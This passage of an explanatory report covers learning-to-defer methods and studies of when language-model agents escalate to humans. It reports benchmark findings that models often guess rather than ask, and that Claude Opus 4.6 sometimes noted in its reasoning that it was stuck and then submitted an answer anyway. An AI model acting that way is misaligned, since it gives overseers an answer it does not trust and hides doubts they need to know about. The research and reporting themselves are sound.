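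Verma and Nalisnick's remedy replaces the shared softmax with separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each class and one for whether the expert will be right. Each produces a probability between 0 and 1. In their experiments, the average difference fell to 3.01 points, and accuracy was comparable or better. The new loss is also consistent. However, the class probabilities no longer add up to 1, so only the probability of the most likely class is usable. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that separate classifiers may do worse when data are scarce or one class is much rarer than another.

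*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) traces the impossible estimates to the symmetry of the earlier loss rather than to the softmax function. That loss treats "defer" as another class. The paper derives an asymmetric softmax loss that is consistent and always gives valid probabilities.

### When the model is too simple to fit everything

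Consistency does not guarantee a good result for a bank that uses a simple model, such as a linear one, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off. Suppose a linear formula can predict repayment perfectly for salaried applicants, and the officer is perfect on self-employed ones. A linear classifier and a linear rejector could then together avoid all errors. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, built artificial data of this kind and found that none of the earlier consistent losses produced this pair.

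The surrogate with the extra class fails here because it still penalises the classifier on files that the system defers. Suppose the officer is right and the share of "defer" is 0.98, with 0.01 for each class. Deferring is correct, but the loss is −ln 0.01 − ln 0.98 = 4.63. To lower it, the network has to fit the self-employed applicants too. A linear model can do that only by misclassifying some salaried applicants.

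Mozannar and colleagues propose a loss that adds the two shares before taking the logarithm:

−2 × ln(share of the true class + 1{m = y} × share of "defer")

On the same file, this loss is −2 × ln 0.99 = 0.02. When the officer is right, the network can lower the loss equally well by fitting the outcome or by deferring. The loss is realizable-consistent, meaning that if the chosen type of model contains a classifier and deferral rule that together make no errors, minimising the loss finds such a pair. This holds for linear models and common neural networks. Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether their loss is also consistent in the ordinary sense. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) later derived a family of realizable-consistent losses for several experts.

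A computer may not be able to reach the minimum that the guarantee describes. Mozannar and colleagues prove that even when a perfect linear pair exists, no efficient algorithm can always find a linear pair that does even slightly better than a coin toss, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Without deferral, an efficient algorithm can always find a perfect linear classifier if one exists. The new loss has several local minima, so gradient descent could stop at one that isn't the lowest, although it reached zero training error in their simulations with perfectly separable data.

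The paper also gives an exact method for smaller datasets, a mixed-integer linear programme. For each training file, one yes-or-no variable records whether the rejector defers it and another whether the classifier gets it wrong. A solver searches for the weights that give the fewest joint errors on those files. With 1,000 noisy artificial examples, the programme had an error rate of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the new loss and 21.4% for the best older method. The best possible rate was 7.5%.

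The programme can also include rules that a gradient method has trouble enforcing, such as a cap on the share of files deferred or equal error rates for two groups. The second rule may matter because deferring to a fair reviewer doesn't guarantee a fair system. In an experiment on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.449 for a system that deferred to that expert by comparing confidence.

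A classifier that specialises in this way may perform poorly on the files it has learned to leave to the officer. If she is away and the bank uses the model for every file, it may do worse than an ordinary classifier. Mozannar and colleagues offer a version of their loss with an added term that makes the classifier fit all the files, but this version lacks the realizable guarantee.

### Training the model first

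A simpler approach is to train the classifier on its own, then fit a second model to predict whether the officer will be right. The system defers when the officer's estimated probability of being right is higher than the classifier's. This staged training uses standard tools at both steps. It is also consistent, because it gives the best rule if both estimates are perfect.

The weakness of staged training is that the classifier can't adapt to the officer. In the example with salaried and self-employed applicants, it would fit one linear formula to everyone and might do badly on both groups. Mozannar and Sontag simulated this situation 200 times, with 1,000 training examples each time. Joint training beat staged training by 6.39 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 3.71 to 9.06. But this result came from a version of their loss that ignores the outcome on every file the expert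 gets right, and that version is not consistent. The consistent version only matched staged training.

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, bound how much worse staged training can be than joint training. They measure a model type's flexibility by its VC dimension, the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. If the classifier has dimension d, staged training is worse by at least 1/(d + 1) for some combination of data and expert. A linear classifier with nine features has dimension 10, so its worst-case gap is at least 9 percentage points. For well-chosen model types, the gap is at most the rejector's dimension divided by the classifier's, so a rejector of dimension 10 and a classifier of dimension 1,000 would limit it to 1 point. A bank with a large neural network therefore has less to gain from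 joint training than one with a short scorecard.

Whether joint or staged training works better also depends on the amount and type of data. With only 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images, all with the expert's answers, Mozannar and Sontag's joint system was 70.12% accurate and the staged system 62.33%, because staged training had to fit two networks to the same small set. Charusaie and colleagues found that staged training did better when many images had true labels but only a few had the expert's answers, because it can use every image to train the classifier, whereas joint training needs both labels on each one.

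The bank can narrow this difference by predicting the missing answers. Mozannar and Sontag had 50,000 images without human answers and 5,000 with them. The human answers were sampled from real annotators, who were right about 95.2% of the time. They trained a model to predict where a person would err, used it to fill in the missing answers, and then trained jointly. Joint training reached 96.29% accuracy, compared with 95.09% for staged training. However, the joint system sent 48% of the images to a person and the staged system sent 21%, so part of the gain came from more than twice as many human reviews.

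The methods differ little on most real data. Mozannar and colleagues compared them on nine tasks with human answers, including chest X-rays, offensive tweets and predictions of reoffending. Their own loss beat staged training on six of the nine, by at most 1.2 points. A plain threshold on the classifier's confidence, which ignores the person, beat their loss on five. Some test sets were so small that a difference of one point meant two or three images. The differences were much larger with a simulated expert who was perfect on five classes of CIFAR-10 and guessed on the rest: their loss reached 79.5%, the plain threshold 74.7% and staged training 62.1%. Joint training seems most worthwhile when the reviewer's strengths are very uneven and the model is too simple, or has too little data, to do everything well. Mozannar and colleagues suggest trying staged training first.

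A bank can also use conformal prediction to build a rejector without any human answers. This method gives each file a set of plausible answers, using a probability cut-off chosen so that the set contains the true answer at a target rate, say 90%. The model decides when the set has one answer and defers when it has two. For the model in the earlier table, the cut-off would be 40%. The clear files would get one answer and the doubtful ones two, and the sets would contain the true answer on 97 of the 100 files. But the 90% guarantee is an average over all files, including those whose sets contain both answers and so can't be wrong. If the sets missed the true answer on exactly 10 files, all 10 would be among the 60 that the model kept, and it would be right on only 83% of those. The method also doesn't account for whether the officer would do better.

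### Several reviewers and new ones

With several officers, the network gets one "defer" option for each. The loss adds a term −ln(share of that officer) for every officer who was right on the file. The best rule gives each file to the officer or model most likely to be right. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) allows each officer a different cost, which can combine her errors with a fee.

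They also prove a guarantee for the type of model in use, not just for all possible functions. In the simplest case, that type includes the best possible function. Then, with n officers, if the surrogate loss is within ε of its minimum, the joint loss is within √2 × (n + 1) × √ε of its own minimum. Going from one officer to five triples this bound, so the bank would have to bring the surrogate loss nine times closer to its minimum to keep the same guarantee.

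Adding officers can also make the trained system worse, although the best possible system can only improve. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, attribute this to the denominator of the shares, which is 1 + h(x) with one officer but 1 plus the sum of all their accuracies with several. For a doubtful file with class probabilities of 60% and 40%, and officers who are each right 80% of the time, the shares of the two classes are 0.33 and 0.22 with one officer, a gap of 0.11. With ten officers, they are 0.067 and 0.044, a gap of 0.02. Such small differences are hard for the network to learn, so the classifier underfits. Even an officer who duplicates another adds to the sum and narrows the gap.

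Liu and colleagues demonstrated the effect on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, by adding simulated experts who each specialised in five dog breeds. Adding experts made the group more accurate, but the classifier became less accurate, and then so did the whole system. Earlier studies had found underfitting with a single expert only when deferral carried an extra penalty, and the corrections for that problem don't help here.

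Liu and colleagues' remedy adds only one officer's term for each file, that of the officer with the highest current score among those who were right. The bank already knows who was right on the training files, so the method needs no new data. Liu and colleagues prove that it is consistent and recovers both the class probabilities and the officers' accuracies, and they report better results with simulated and real experts. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) goes further and drops the shared list of classes and experts, which avoids the problem by construction.

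All these systems are trained on the specific officers they defer to. When a new officer joins, the bank would have to train again or use a rejector fitted to the average officer, which sends the same files to an excellent newcomer as to a poor one. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) gives the rejector a second input, a small set of past cases with the newcomer's answers. The network learns from many other reviewers how to turn such a set into a description of someone's abilities. One version gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current one, so it can defer to a generally weak reviewer on the kinds of files she judges well.

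The researchers trained the system with ten simulated experts and replaced five of them for the tests. Each context set had 50 labelled cases for CIFAR-10 and for traffic signs, and 140 for skin lesions. When the experts had different specialities, the system was more accurate than one fitted to the average expert, but this advantage shrank as the experts became more alike. With no context set, the system decided nearly 99% of cases itself. Context sets for real reviewers may need to be larger. If an officer is right on 40 of 50 files, the 95% interval for her overall accuracy is roughly 69% to 91%, and the rejector has to estimate her accuracy on particular kinds of file.

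### Learning when to advise

An adviser that can abstain needs a different training target. The officer decides every file, so the system has to predict whether she will be right more often with a recommendation than without one. Advice helps when she is wrong, the model is right and she switches, and harms when she is right, the model is wrong and she switches. On a given kind of file, the change in her accuracy is

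P(she is wrong, the model is right) × s₁ − P(she is right, the model is wrong) × s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the probabilities that she switches in the two situations.

Suppose that officer A and the model make independent errors, and that she switches to the model's answer in half of their disagreements. On doubtful files, she is right 80% of the time and the model 60%, so only the model is right on 12% of files and only she is right on 32%. Advice therefore lowers her accuracy on these files by 10 percentage points. On clear files, where she is right 90% of the time and the model 95%, advice raises her accuracy by 2.5 points. The system should then advise on the clear files only. But if she can often tell when the model is wrong, and switches in 80% of the disagreements where the model is right and 10% of those where she is right, advice on the doubtful files raises her accuracy by 6.4 points,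 even though the model is less accurate than she is.

A policy that only compares the two accuracies can't distinguish between these officers. To show how people respond to advice, the training data have to include the officer's first answer, the recommendation and her final answer on each file. Noti and Chen (2023) and Wolczynski and colleagues (2025) trained policies on people's responses to advice. Such a policy also has to adapt to the officer over time, because her trust in the model may change as she sees how often it is right.

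### How many human answers each method needs

Human answers are often the scarcest part of the data. A bank may have the outcomes of 50,000 loans but only a few thousand files with the independent judgement of the officer who will receive the deferred cases.

| Method | Human answers needed | Number in an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold or conformal prediction | None for training | None |
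| Model first, rejector second | Answers on some of the cases | 5,000, plus 50,000 cases without (Mozannar and Sontag) |
| Joint training with a surrogate | Answers on every case, or on some if a model predicts the rest | 2,000 with no other data; 5,000 plus 50,000 predicted (Mozannar and Sontag) |
| Exact programme for linear models | Answers on every case | 1,000 simulated (Mozannar and colleagues) |
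| Several known reviewers | Usually every reviewer's answer on every case | Five reviewers and 10,000 cases would take 50,000 |
| Reviewers not seen in training | Answers from many others, then a small set from each newcomer | 50 or 140 per newcomer, simulated (Tailor and colleagues) |
| Learning when to advise | A first and a final answer on each advised case | Depends on how much responses vary |

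The nine real tasks had between about 1,000 and 25,000 cases each, and the researchers used 70% of each task's cases for training. A bank may need more or fewer cases than they used.

Choosing which cases to ask the person about can reduce the number of answers needed. Charusaie and colleagues keep a list of candidate rules for predicting when the person errs, and ask for her answer only on cases where the rules not yet ruled out disagree. The system then uses the learned rule to fill in her answers on the other cases. In theory, reducing the error rate tenfold takes about 100 times as many answers if the cases are chosen at random, but only a fixed number of extra answers with this method. The proof assumes that one of the candidate rules predicts her errors perfectly, which is unlikely for someone who might judge the same file differently on another day.

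Even a large number of past decisions can mislead a model if officers relied on information that the files don't record. Suppose 100 applicants have short credit histories, and an officer interviews them all. She approves the 50 who impress her, and 45 of them repay. She refuses the other 50, of whom 25 would have repaid. The bank sees outcomes only for the loans it made, so its records show a 90% repayment rate for applicants with short credit histories. A model trained on those records will approve all such applicants without an interview, and only 70% will repay. This problem is called hidden confounding, and more records of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong figure. To correct it, the bank would need to record what the officer learned in the interviews, or approve some applicants regardless of what she learned.

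## Getting language-model agents to escalate

A bank can set the threshold for a trained rejector, but a language-model agent usually has no separate rejector. It decides whether to stop and ask by generating text, so the bank has no explicit confidence score or threshold to adjust. The bank can instead estimate the model's confidence by asking how sure it is, checking the probabilities it gave to the words it produced, or observing what it does.

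An agent also makes this choice, if only implicitly, at every step of a task. Suppose a loan file takes 20 steps, the agent has a 97% chance of getting each one right, and one wrong step spoils the file at a cost of £400. If errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps are right is only 54%, and the expected loss on the file is about £180, so a reliable £20 check of the finished file would be well worth buying. But an agent that compares each step with the 95% threshold would never ask for the check, because the expected loss from any single step is at most £12.

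### Implicit thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested the simplest case, with only one such choice per task. They used eight models, two each from the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The models predicted real decisions people had made: whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd-workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

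Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read the case, gave a one-sentence reason and made a prediction. In most trials it also read an accuracy signal from a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases by their features. For example, it might read that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second turn, the model saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The signal let the researchers vary how much reason the model had to be confident without relying on the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

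They then compared how often each model escalated at each level of signalled accuracy, fitted a straight line, and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%. This is the model's implicit threshold, below which it escalates more often than not. The last column of the table applies the earlier cost rule in reverse to show what an error would have to cost for that threshold to be right, assuming a faultless review costs £20.

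| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | £43 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | £45 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | £105 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | £133 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | £222 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | £250 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that the fitted line never falls to 50%, so the model would usually escalate even if the signal indicated 100% accuracy. Size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model's threshold is 25 points higher than the smaller one's, while GPT-5-mini's is 38 points lower than that of the smaller GPT-5-nano. A bank that upgraded from nano to mini and changed nothing else would get far fewer escalations. If each error cost £400, the proper threshold would be 95%, and six of the eight models would act too readily.

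The prompts in these trials didn't specify how bad a mistake was compared with an escalation, so no threshold was right or wrong, and the figures describe only what the models do by default. Using a single crossing point also hides the fact that several models escalated more at some higher accuracies than at lower ones. The signalled accuracy is that of a simple rule, so when a model predicts against the rule, its chance of being right is different.

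The researchers removed the signal to find out how accurate the models thought they were. If a model escalates 30% of loan cases without a signal, and also escalates 30% when the signal is 85%, its behaviour implies that it puts its own accuracy at about 85%. This implied estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of a model and a type of case. The models' actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%, while their implied estimates averaged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B. The method assumes that a model responds to its own estimate of its accuracy as it would to a stated figure, which nobody can check directly.

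GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan cases and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some toxic comments. Confidence and caution also vary separately. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest implied estimate of its own accuracy and still had one of the highest thresholds, so a bank that sees an agent escalate often can't conclude that the agent has low confidence in its answers.

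As a robustness check, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should save. The six models they tested on these dilemmas escalated between 68% and 100% of the time, and the signal made little difference. The researchers take this as a sign that the models recognise questions without an objective answer, but training to avoid taking sides on moral questions could produce the same result.

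### Prompting and fine-tuning

The researchers next tried to get two of the models to use a chosen threshold. They set the cost of an error at four times the cost of an escalation, which makes the right threshold 75%, and counted how often each model's choice matched this threshold. All the prompts included the accuracy signal. Some also stated the costs, and some runs gave the model more room for extended reasoning in text before it answered.

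| Added to the accuracy signal | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Stated costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B needed both reasoning and stated costs to improve much. With reasoning alone, it predicted more accurately but escalated less, and so acted too often. GPT-5-mini improved with stated costs alone, perhaps because OpenAI's lowest reasoning setting doesn't switch reasoning off completely. The reasoning runs used only 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so their figures are less certain. Even in the best result, about one choice in eight was wrong, although the prompt contained both numbers needed to choose correctly.

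Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on written-out calculations. The model learned to work out the error rate from the signalled accuracy, multiply it by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. At a signalled accuracy of 91% and a ratio of 4:1, for example, it multiplies 9% by 4 to get 0.36, which is below 1, so it acts. The training examples covered bookings, loans and comments at six cost ratios from 2:1 to 50:1. The fine-tuned model chose correctly in at least 98.3% of trials on every dataset and with every wording of the costs. It scored 100% on films, which the training had left out.

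When the researchers removed the signal, accuracy fell to 84.7% on bookings and 84.0% on loans. The model still did the same calculation with correct arithmetic, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even the 84% score overstates how well the model judges individual cases. At the six cost ratios, the correct confidence thresholds for acting are 50%, 75%, 87.5%, 90%, 95% and 98%. A model that assumed 80% accuracy on every case would act at the two lowest ratios and escalate at the other four, without looking at the case. Escalating is almost always correct at 50:1, because hardly any prediction is 98% certain. The right choice depends much more on the individual case at 4:1, where the fine-tuned model scored between 48% and 68%.

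The training had therefore taught the model to apply the rule but not to estimate its own accuracy. A bank using this model would still have to supply a calibrated estimate for each case. For ordinary loan applications, it could get one from past files, as the decision tree did, or train a separate rejector. Neither is easy for a rare step, such as reconciling two payslips that name different employers.

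### Escalating partway through an answer

An estimate might also come from the model's output while the model is still producing it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proposes Bayesian self-escalation, in which a small model hands a task to a stronger one when the small model seems likely to fail. The decision has the same form as an escalation to an officer, though no person is involved and the stronger model's accuracy and price replace the officer's.

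The system estimates the small model's chance of success after every token (a word or part of a word) the model writes. It escalates when this estimate, called the posterior, falls below a threshold. At each token, the system records signs of uncertainty, such as how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens. Past attempts with known results show how common each reading is in successes and in failures, and the system multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of the two. Suppose the small model succeeds on 60% of tasks, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A reading that is twice as common in failures halves the odds to 0.75, or a 43% chance of success. A second such reading lowers the chance to 27%.

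At the last token, the earlier rule for a reviewer who makes mistakes gives the best threshold. Before then, the system has a reason to wait, because the next few tokens may show whether it needs to escalate. Shaikh gives an example with 40 tokens, a stronger model that is right 90% of the time, and a penalty for escalating that is 15% of the penalty for an error. The best threshold starts at 2%, rises slowly to 8%, and jumps to 75% at the last token, which is 90% minus 15%. A rule that ignored the value of waiting would start at about 83% and escalate 62% of the tasks after one token.

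The evidence for the method is partly simulated. On 40,000 artificial tasks built to satisfy the theory's assumptions, the optimal policy escalated 40% of tasks and reached 96.0% accuracy, compared with 90.1% for the stronger model alone. Shaikh warns against giving that margin any weight, because it arises from the simulated stronger model being equally good at easy and hard tasks. In a second, more instructive simulation, Shaikh gave some failing attempts the signals of successful ones, so that the small model was confidently wrong. As the share of such attempts rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though more of the tasks the small model kept now needed help.

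Shaikh proves a limit on this kind of loss. If the threshold is set where finishing and escalating cost the same, the extra cost per task is at most the cost of an error times the average gap between the estimated and true probability of success. If an error costs £400, estimates off by an average of 5 percentage points waste at most £20 a file.

The test on real models was much smaller. Shaikh used two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 257 short programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% and the larger one 80.9%. The larger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, so even with perfect escalation the pair could have solved at most 83.3%. The running estimate ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 51% of the time at the start of the answer, no better than chance, and 76% of the time at the end.

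With a fixed threshold of 50%, the system escalated 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and solved 74.7%. It produced 2% fewer tokens than the small model working alone, because it abandoned attempts that were likely to fail. A system that let the small model finish before choosing what to escalate needed 41% more tokens than the small model alone to reach 75%. Tokens from both models count equally in these figures, so the saving in money would be different.

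This was a single run with one pair of models, and it used a fixed threshold, so it did not test the optimal policy from the simulation. The saving would also matter less to a bank that escalates to people, since a few hundred tokens cost far less than £20 of an officer's time. The bank would benefit more from a reliable estimate before the agent does something irreversible, but the estimate was weakest at the start of an answer.

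### Noticing that information is missing

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told their models, in effect, when to consider escalating. In a longer task, an agent first has to notice that it lacks information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 programming and database tasks. Annotators removed, blurred or contradicted an average of about four pieces of information in each task. An agent could recover a piece only by asking a simulated person a specific question about it. Most of the gaps became visible only as the agent worked. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, and about 11% when it had only the task description.

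Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information at the start, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask. Each task requires every missing piece of information, so an agent that finds most of them still fails.

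The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks, though over half its questions were relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 59% of the gaps, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. In 45% of cases in one category of failure, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. Better calibration alone would not fix this failure to act on doubt.

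These results are already dated. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, at 27.7%. By late October, Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 79.7%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 66.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 65.3%. The two lists probably use the same measure, and if so, newer models have closed much of the gap on this benchmark.

Training may explain some of the improvement. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour. The model earned 0.3 for each question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and received a final reward that depended on the share of gaps it found. It then asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped it with programming. Developers may have trained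 newer models in a similar way, but two-thirds of the benchmark's tasks are public, so some models may have been trained on them.

A model that requests help more often isn't necessarily better at detecting what it lacks. ProactiveBench, a test of 22 models that process images, includes pictures that a model can interpret only if it requests help, such as moving an object that blocks the view. According to The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find*, the researchers replaced the useful requests with pointless ones, such as rewinding the video when the task was to interpret a sketch. Models that had seemed willing to request help chose the pointless requests just as readily, and one model's rate rose from 37% to 49%. The researchers also trained two small models with a larger reward for a correct answer than for a request, so that requesting help was the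 better option only when the model was stuck. Both then did better than all 22 models.

An agent should also ask only about things that could change its decision. Pu, Lee and Denton (2026), in *LHAW*, sort missing information by this standard. They delete part of a task's instructions, run agents on what remains, and see whether the results suffer. Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, applies a stricter test to 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts. Optimisation software identifies which missing facts would change the best plan, and each task includes similarly worded facts that would not. Four frontier models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so they were only slightly better than chance at asking about the right facts.

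Zhou also compared simulated users with 19 real participants. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies. The simulated person in HiL-Bench provides missing information whenever the agent asks about it, so agents probably score higher on the benchmark than they would with real colleagues.

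Searching isn't always a safe substitute for asking the user. DiscoBench, from Tencent and Tsinghua University, tests search agents on 211 questions with ambiguities the user could resolve. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* reports that the best of eleven models from 2026 answered 43.1% correctly when the instructions did not mention ambiguity, and that repeated searching often did worse than guessing. An agent that picks the wrong person or year early on will still find plenty of material about it. The rule from Wang and colleagues for when to search and when to ask assumes that a successful search always gives the right answer, so it would undervalue asking in cases like these.

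### How often deployed agents ask

Developers can see how often their agents stop to ask in real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a summary of the study by Cosmic, a software vendor, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

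Anthropic also had Claude classify why the agent stopped:

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only some of these stops are escalations. The agent hands a decision to the user when it asks them to choose between approaches or give approval, but not when it asks for a password. Counting every stop would therefore overstate how often the agent escalates.

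Anthropic takes the fact that the agent asks more often on complex tasks as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features may affect the rate. Complex tasks may contain more steps per turn, which could raise the rate per turn even if the agent asks no more often per step. The study doesn't compare the error rate on steps where the agent asked with the rate on steps where it went ahead, which would be a better test.

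The user's settings also affect when an agent escalates. By default, Claude Code needs approval for each action, which is a fixed trigger for escalation. New users turned this off in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, which gives the agent more of the choice about when to escalate.

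A company can also have people carry out a task without handing them the decision. In September 2026 Meta tested this with Muse, a personal agent that can call businesses to book a haircut or ask for a quote. According to Financial Express' *Why are Meta employees concerned about Muse’s phone calls?*, some businesses hung up when they heard an AI, so Meta let Muse pass requests to human callers for half of its employees. Because a rejected call is an obvious failure, a system can respond to it without estimating its own accuracy.

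The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse* quotes a Meta vice-president as saying that human callers succeeded 95% to 98% of the time in some tests, and that the AI had a lower, unspecified success rate. Google also used human callers for Duplex, its earlier calling system. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* reports that about a quarter of Duplex calls in 2019 began with a person and 15% of the rest needed one later, so people were involved in about 36% of calls.

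Meta's employees objected that contractors might hear private information users had meant only for the AI. The vice-president called the lack of proper disclosure "a miss", and Meta withdrew the feature for the time being. A handoff can therefore reduce the customer's privacy as well as take up someone's time, and an agent that considers only the time will hand off too much.

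## What to tell the person who receives the case

The bank chooses what a loan officer sees when she opens a deferred file. It can tell her that the model didn't decide the application, or just put the file in her queue. It can show or withhold the answer the model would have given, add reasons or a confidence figure, and train her beforehand on what the model does well. If a better message raised officer A's accuracy on the 40 doubtful applications from 80% to 85%, joint accuracy would rise from 89% to 91% with no change to the model.

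### Whether to say that the AI deferred

Bondi and colleagues tested the effect of the message with their wildlife photographs. They recruited 198 people through Prolific, an online panel, and trained them briefly. Each person then judged 80 images that the AI had deferred, on a scale from "definitely no animal present" to "definitely animal present". Every image came with one of four messages: only the image's number, a notice that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both the notice and the prediction. Each person saw 20 images with each message, and the researchers varied which images came with which message.

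| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 58.4% |
| Deferral notice only | 61.9% |
| Prediction only | about 57% |
| Both | about 59% |

The paper states the first two figures, and its averages imply the other two. All four are low because the images were hard. Guessing alone would score 50%. The deferral notice raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, averaged over the messages with and without a prediction. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

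Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, but they didn't test this explanation. They recommend that later studies record how long people take. Two experts who worked with the same collection of photographs also took the survey. Both did better with the notice, but the messages otherwise affected them somewhat differently. Two people are too few to show how experts respond, and the researchers don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks or levels of expertise.

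The design may also have exaggerated the effect. The participants didn't know that the AI had deferred all 80 images, so they may have assumed that images without a notice were easy. A loan officer whose queue contains only deferred files already knows that the model was unsure about each one, so a notice may add little. It would add more in a mixed queue, such as one that also contains large loans that a fixed trigger sends to her regardless of the model's confidence.

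### Whether to show the tentative answer

A model that defers usually still has a best guess. In the same experiment, showing people this guess lowered their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over the messages with and without the notice. The likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Agreement with the guess rose by 8 percentage points when people saw it, with a rise of 11.6 points for judgements they were unsure of and 4.5 points for those they were confident about.

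Anchoring led to a loss because the images that were hard for the model were also hard for people, as the accuracy figures for the two halves show. Without that overlap, following the model might have helped as often as it hurt, since the researchers had chosen the 80 images so that it was right on exactly half.

| Message | Images the model got right | Images the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66% | 51% |
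| Prediction only | 71% | 42% |

Without any message, people were right on 66% of the images that the model got right, so a correct prediction could help only with the other 34%. Correct predictions raised their accuracy by 5.1 points, about 15% of the possible gain. On the images that the model got wrong, people were right 51% of the time without a message, and wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points, about 17% of the possible loss. People were therefore about equally likely to follow right and wrong predictions, but the wrong ones had a larger effect because people had more right answers to lose than wrong answers to fix.

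The deferral notice seems to have limited the harm from wrong predictions. On images the model got wrong, people's accuracy dropped to 41.9% when they saw the prediction alone, but stayed close to 50% when they also saw the notice. Even so, people who saw both did worse overall than people who saw only the notice.

The effect of showing a prediction depends on how often the model is right about the cases it defers. A prediction shown alone raises accuracy by 5.1 points where the model is right and lowers it by 8.7 where it is wrong, so it would leave overall accuracy unchanged if the model were right on 63% of deferred cases. Bondi and colleagues' model was right on 57.7% of all the test images it deferred, so showing its predictions on all of them would have lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points, compared with 1.8 on the selected images. The bank's model is right on 60% of doubtful applications,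 so the loss there would be smaller still.

A bank where errors are expensive might set its threshold at 95%. It would then defer many files on which the model has a 90% chance of being right, and at the same rates, the prediction would help on those files. But these rates come from lay people looking at photographs, so a bank would have to measure how its own officers respond.

The training may also have made participants too trusting. The AI was right on nine of the ten images they practised on with its help, but on only half of the images in the test. An officer who hears that a model is 81% accurate overall could likewise trust it too much on deferred files, where it is 60% accurate.

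### Whether to give reasons

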